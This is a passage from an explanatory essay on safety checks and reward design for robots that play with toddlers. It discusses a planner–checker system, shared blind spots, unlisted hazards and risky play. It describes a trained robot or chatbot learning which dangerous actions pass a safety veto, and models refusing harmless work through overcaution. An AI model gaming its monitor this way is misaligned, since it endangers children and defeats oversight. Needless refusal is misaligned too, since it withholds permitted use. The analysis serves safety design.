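If models judge danger better when someone asks them about it, a robot could ask before every action. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built a system that does this. One model plans, and a second gives the plan a safety score s between 0 and 1 after looking at the current camera images. The robot goes ahead only if

s > τ

where τ is a threshold. The second model checks the task before the robot starts, each action before it begins, and steps such as opening the gripper or pouring just before they happen.

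Without these checks, the six planning models that Zhu and colleagues tested caused actual or potential harm in 9% to 77% of runs. With them, harm fell for all six, and four caused none on the physical robot. But there were only 13 physical tasks, and if the true rate of harm were 20%, running each task once would still have about a 5% chance of producing no harm. The checks also have to be quick, because a toddler would not wait three minutes for a robot to roll a ball. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, so Zhu and colleagues switched to a faster model that only gives scores.

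The planner and the checking model in LEASH read the same written safety policy. This lets the planner avoid proposals that the checker would reject, but if the policy omits a danger, it warns neither model. Models with similar training may also overlook other dangers in common. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous action in 10 of every 100 tasks, and a checker misses one dangerous action in ten on a general test. If their mistakes were unrelated, one dangerous action per 100 tasks would get through. But the planner proposed these actions because it overlooked the danger. If the checker overlooks the danger in six of the ten, six will get through, despite its good score on the general test. Designers should therefore test the checker on dangerous actions that this planner has proposed.

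Repeated attempts are another weakness, because the planner tries a new action each time the checker rejects one. If the checker misses a dangerous action 5% of the time at random, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten dangerous proposals will pass. LEASH does not train the planner, so the planner cannot learn which dangerous actions tend to pass. A robot trained on laughter with the same checker in place could learn this, as the chatbots did when Williams and colleagues trained them with a veto in place.

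A simple physical check, such as a height sensor, avoids some of these shared errors because it does not depend on a language model's interpretation of the scene. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google combines reasoning about the meaning of an action with lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. Neither is enough alone. For example, a robot can follow a collision-free path and still hand a child a bottle of pills.

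### Dangers missing from the list

Every method so far protects best against dangers that somebody has thought of. In constrained reinforcement learning, an unlisted danger has a cost of 0, so the limit does not restrict it. Blocking the known dangers may even steer the robot towards the unknown ones. If it is not allowed to use glasses, stairs or the sofa edge, it will keep looking for laughter in whatever is left, which might include the looped cord of a window blind.

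Benchmarks have the same gaps. Chang and colleagues began with 57 kinds of hazard and kept 17, dropping those that a robot arm could not cause or the simulator could not represent. The simulator could not represent heat, chemical burns or breakage, so a model could get a perfect score without being tested on the toy robot's broken glass.

A rule that requires evidence for every safety fact can exclude hazards that the available tools don't measure. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot system that could add safety facts to its own instructions only if each fact cited a reading from its tools. This kept out invented numbers. But in each of seven unsafe test runs, the first contact was with the rear of the gripper's right finger, 12 mm below the tip. The tools reported only the tip's position, so the system could not add a fact about the rear of the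 finger.

A list of permitted actions handles unknown dangers better than a list of forbidden ones, because it excludes any action nobody has considered. But it lets the robot discover very little. A permitted action can also become dangerous when conditions change, such as rolling a ball across the kitchen floor after someone has left the oven door open.

### Caution and risky play

A robot can avoid nearly all harm by doing nothing, so Chang and colleagues included 12 harmless scenes to detect needless refusals. Zhu and colleagues noticed that some models became too cautious when people were near a physical robot, although they had carried on smoothly in similar simulated scenes. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can halt a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resume once the area is clear. Stopping near people is sensible in a warehouse, but a child could not play with a toy that did so.

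Children also gain something from moderate danger. Ellen Sandseter, a Norwegian researcher, has described several kinds of risky play that children seek out, including play with great heights, high speed and dangerous tools. The sofa edge and the blanket ride would both count. Even without such games, toddlers fall often. Adolph and colleagues counted an average of 17 falls an hour during free play in *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), so a robot with a strict limit on falls of any kind would have to discourage walking.

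A limit on serious injuries works better than a limit on falls. Suppose a tumbling game on a rug causes a fall in one round out of five, but a serious injury in only one round in a million. Playing on the edge of the sofa causes a fall in one round out of a hundred, and perhaps one in a hundred of those falls is serious, so there is one serious injury in 10,000 rounds. Any limit on falls strict enough to ban the sofa edge would also ban the rug game. A limit of one serious injury per 100,000 rounds would ban the sofa edge and allow the rug game.

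It also matters who controls the danger. A child climbing a low wall decides how high to go and can stop when it feels too high. On the blanket ride, the robot sets the speed and goes faster because the child is laughing, so the child gets the thrill but little practice in judging how much is too much. Designers could therefore set strict limits on what the robot does to a child and looser ones on what it lets the child try nearby. For example, the robot could stay quiet while a toddler climbs over cushions without taking away any of the benefits of risky play.

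### Simpler limits on children's reactions

All of these methods require someone to estimate or define a danger. Companies could instead limit how much a child's reactions affect training.

The simplest restriction is to leave the reactions out of the reward. The robot can still respond to them at the time, for example by stopping a game when the child cries, as long as laughter and crying do not change its policy. This removes the incentive to seek out exciting hazards. It also gives up the benefits of adapting, since the children whose storytelling robot adapted to them learned more words than those with a fixed programme. The restriction does not address dangers from other sources, such as a chatbot's knowledge of where people keep knives.

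Even when the weight of reactions is capped, a small weight can decide the outcome. Suppose laughter counts for 1% of the reward, and the two sofa games score the same on everything else. The edge game is ahead by 0.01 × 2.92, or about 0.03 points, so a robot that always picks the higher score will always pick the edge game. Meta's chatbot was about as unsafe with the smaller weight on hearts as with the larger one.

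A cap on the reward for laughter works only when another part of the reward penalises the danger. If a safety score takes 6 points off every round on the edge (1% of 600), capping laughter at 5.9 points means that the edge never earns more than −0.1. The floor game earns at least 0, so it always scores higher, however much the child laughs on the edge. The cap has to be lower than the smallest penalty that the designers care about, so they still have to know the penalties.

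The third option is to use reactions only to choose among actions that an adult or a well-tested system has already judged safe. The robot can then learn that one child likes songs about frogs and another likes peekaboo, but a child's laughter cannot add an unsafe action, such as going near a staircase, to the approved list. This keeps much of the benefit of learning from children. The makers of the storytelling robot did something similar when they let experts choose its books.

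Limiting a robot to a list of games approved by experts does not protect children from a dangerous game approved by mistake. If one of 200 approved games is dangerous, a robot that picked at random would play it in 0.5% of rounds, but a robot that learns from laughter may play it in most rounds if it is also the funniest. However, this tendency also makes the mistake easier to find, because an adult only has to recheck the few games that the robot plays most often with each child, including when no adult is in the room.
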